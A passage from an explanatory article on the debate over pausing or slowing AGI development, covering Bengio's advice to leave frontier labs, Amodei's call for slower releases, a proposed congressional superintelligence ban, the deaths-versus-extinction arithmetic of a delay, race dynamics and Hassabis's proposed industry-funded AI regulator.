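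Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, went further in a post of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice contradicts the argument in OpenAI's Charter that people who care about safety need to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. An employee who leaves can no longer fix the models, and someone less careful may take the job. But if every cautious researcher stays for that reason, the companies keep the talent they need to go faster.

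On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry must slow its releases of frontier models, though he did not ask for a pause. Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", according to Constantin. The proposal is modest, because a company could release fewer models and still train stronger ones in private. Slower releases would therefore protect the public from misuse more than from a model that escaped its developers.

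Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger measure that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in Reason (November 2026), criticizes the list of traits as so broad that it covers existing systems. Supporters who think existing systems are already too dangerous may want the ban to cover them.

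People who want to ban AGI have the same trouble defining it as people who want to build it. A law that could send someone to prison has to define the term more precisely than an executive does at a product launch. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. That target is clearer, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much help from AI to allow. OpenAI, for example, used earlier models to help supervise Astra's training.

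### The replies

Supporters of AGI reply first that people would die during a delay whom AGI could have saved. Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times as fast, according to The Decoder. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, about 0.4 per cent of the people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

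Someone who agrees with Christiano will think that condition is easy to meet, while someone who puts the whole risk at one in a thousand will never accept a year's delay. The benefits would also come more slowly than the example assumes, since new drugs need years of trials, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold can provide some of those benefits without AGI. The argument for continuing is therefore weaker than it first appears, unless the risk is very small or a delay would not reduce it. The second is a real possibility, because a year's delay would be mostly wasted if nobody learned how to control these systems in that time.

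The other main reply is that a company can't stop its rivals. By pausing alone, it can delay progress only by about the length of its lead. If a laboratory that leads by four months pauses for twelve, a rival will lead for the last eight, and the decisive work may be done by people who worry less about the risks. Altman made essentially the same argument in 2015, and it has become stronger as the number of competitors has grown.

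This argument applies only to stopping alone, so it doesn't rule out an agreement to stop together. Such an agreement would benefit from the fact that large training sites are difficult to hide. OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips at one site to train Astra. But someone who already has a strong model can copy it onto far fewer machines, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

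Hassabis has tried to find a position between stopping and racing. In July he proposed an American standards body, modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers, to test the most advanced models. The industry would pay for it, and the tests would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. That would deal with the problem of one company slowing down while its rivals continue, at least among American companies.

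The regulator in this plan would depend on the industry's money, so it may find it hard to tell the industry to stop. As an American body, it would also have no direct power over laboratories in China. Manyika told Curi that he did not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis". Still, the proposal is notable because it would give a regulator the power to slow AGI down, and it comes from the man who founded DeepMind to build AGI as fast as good science allowed.
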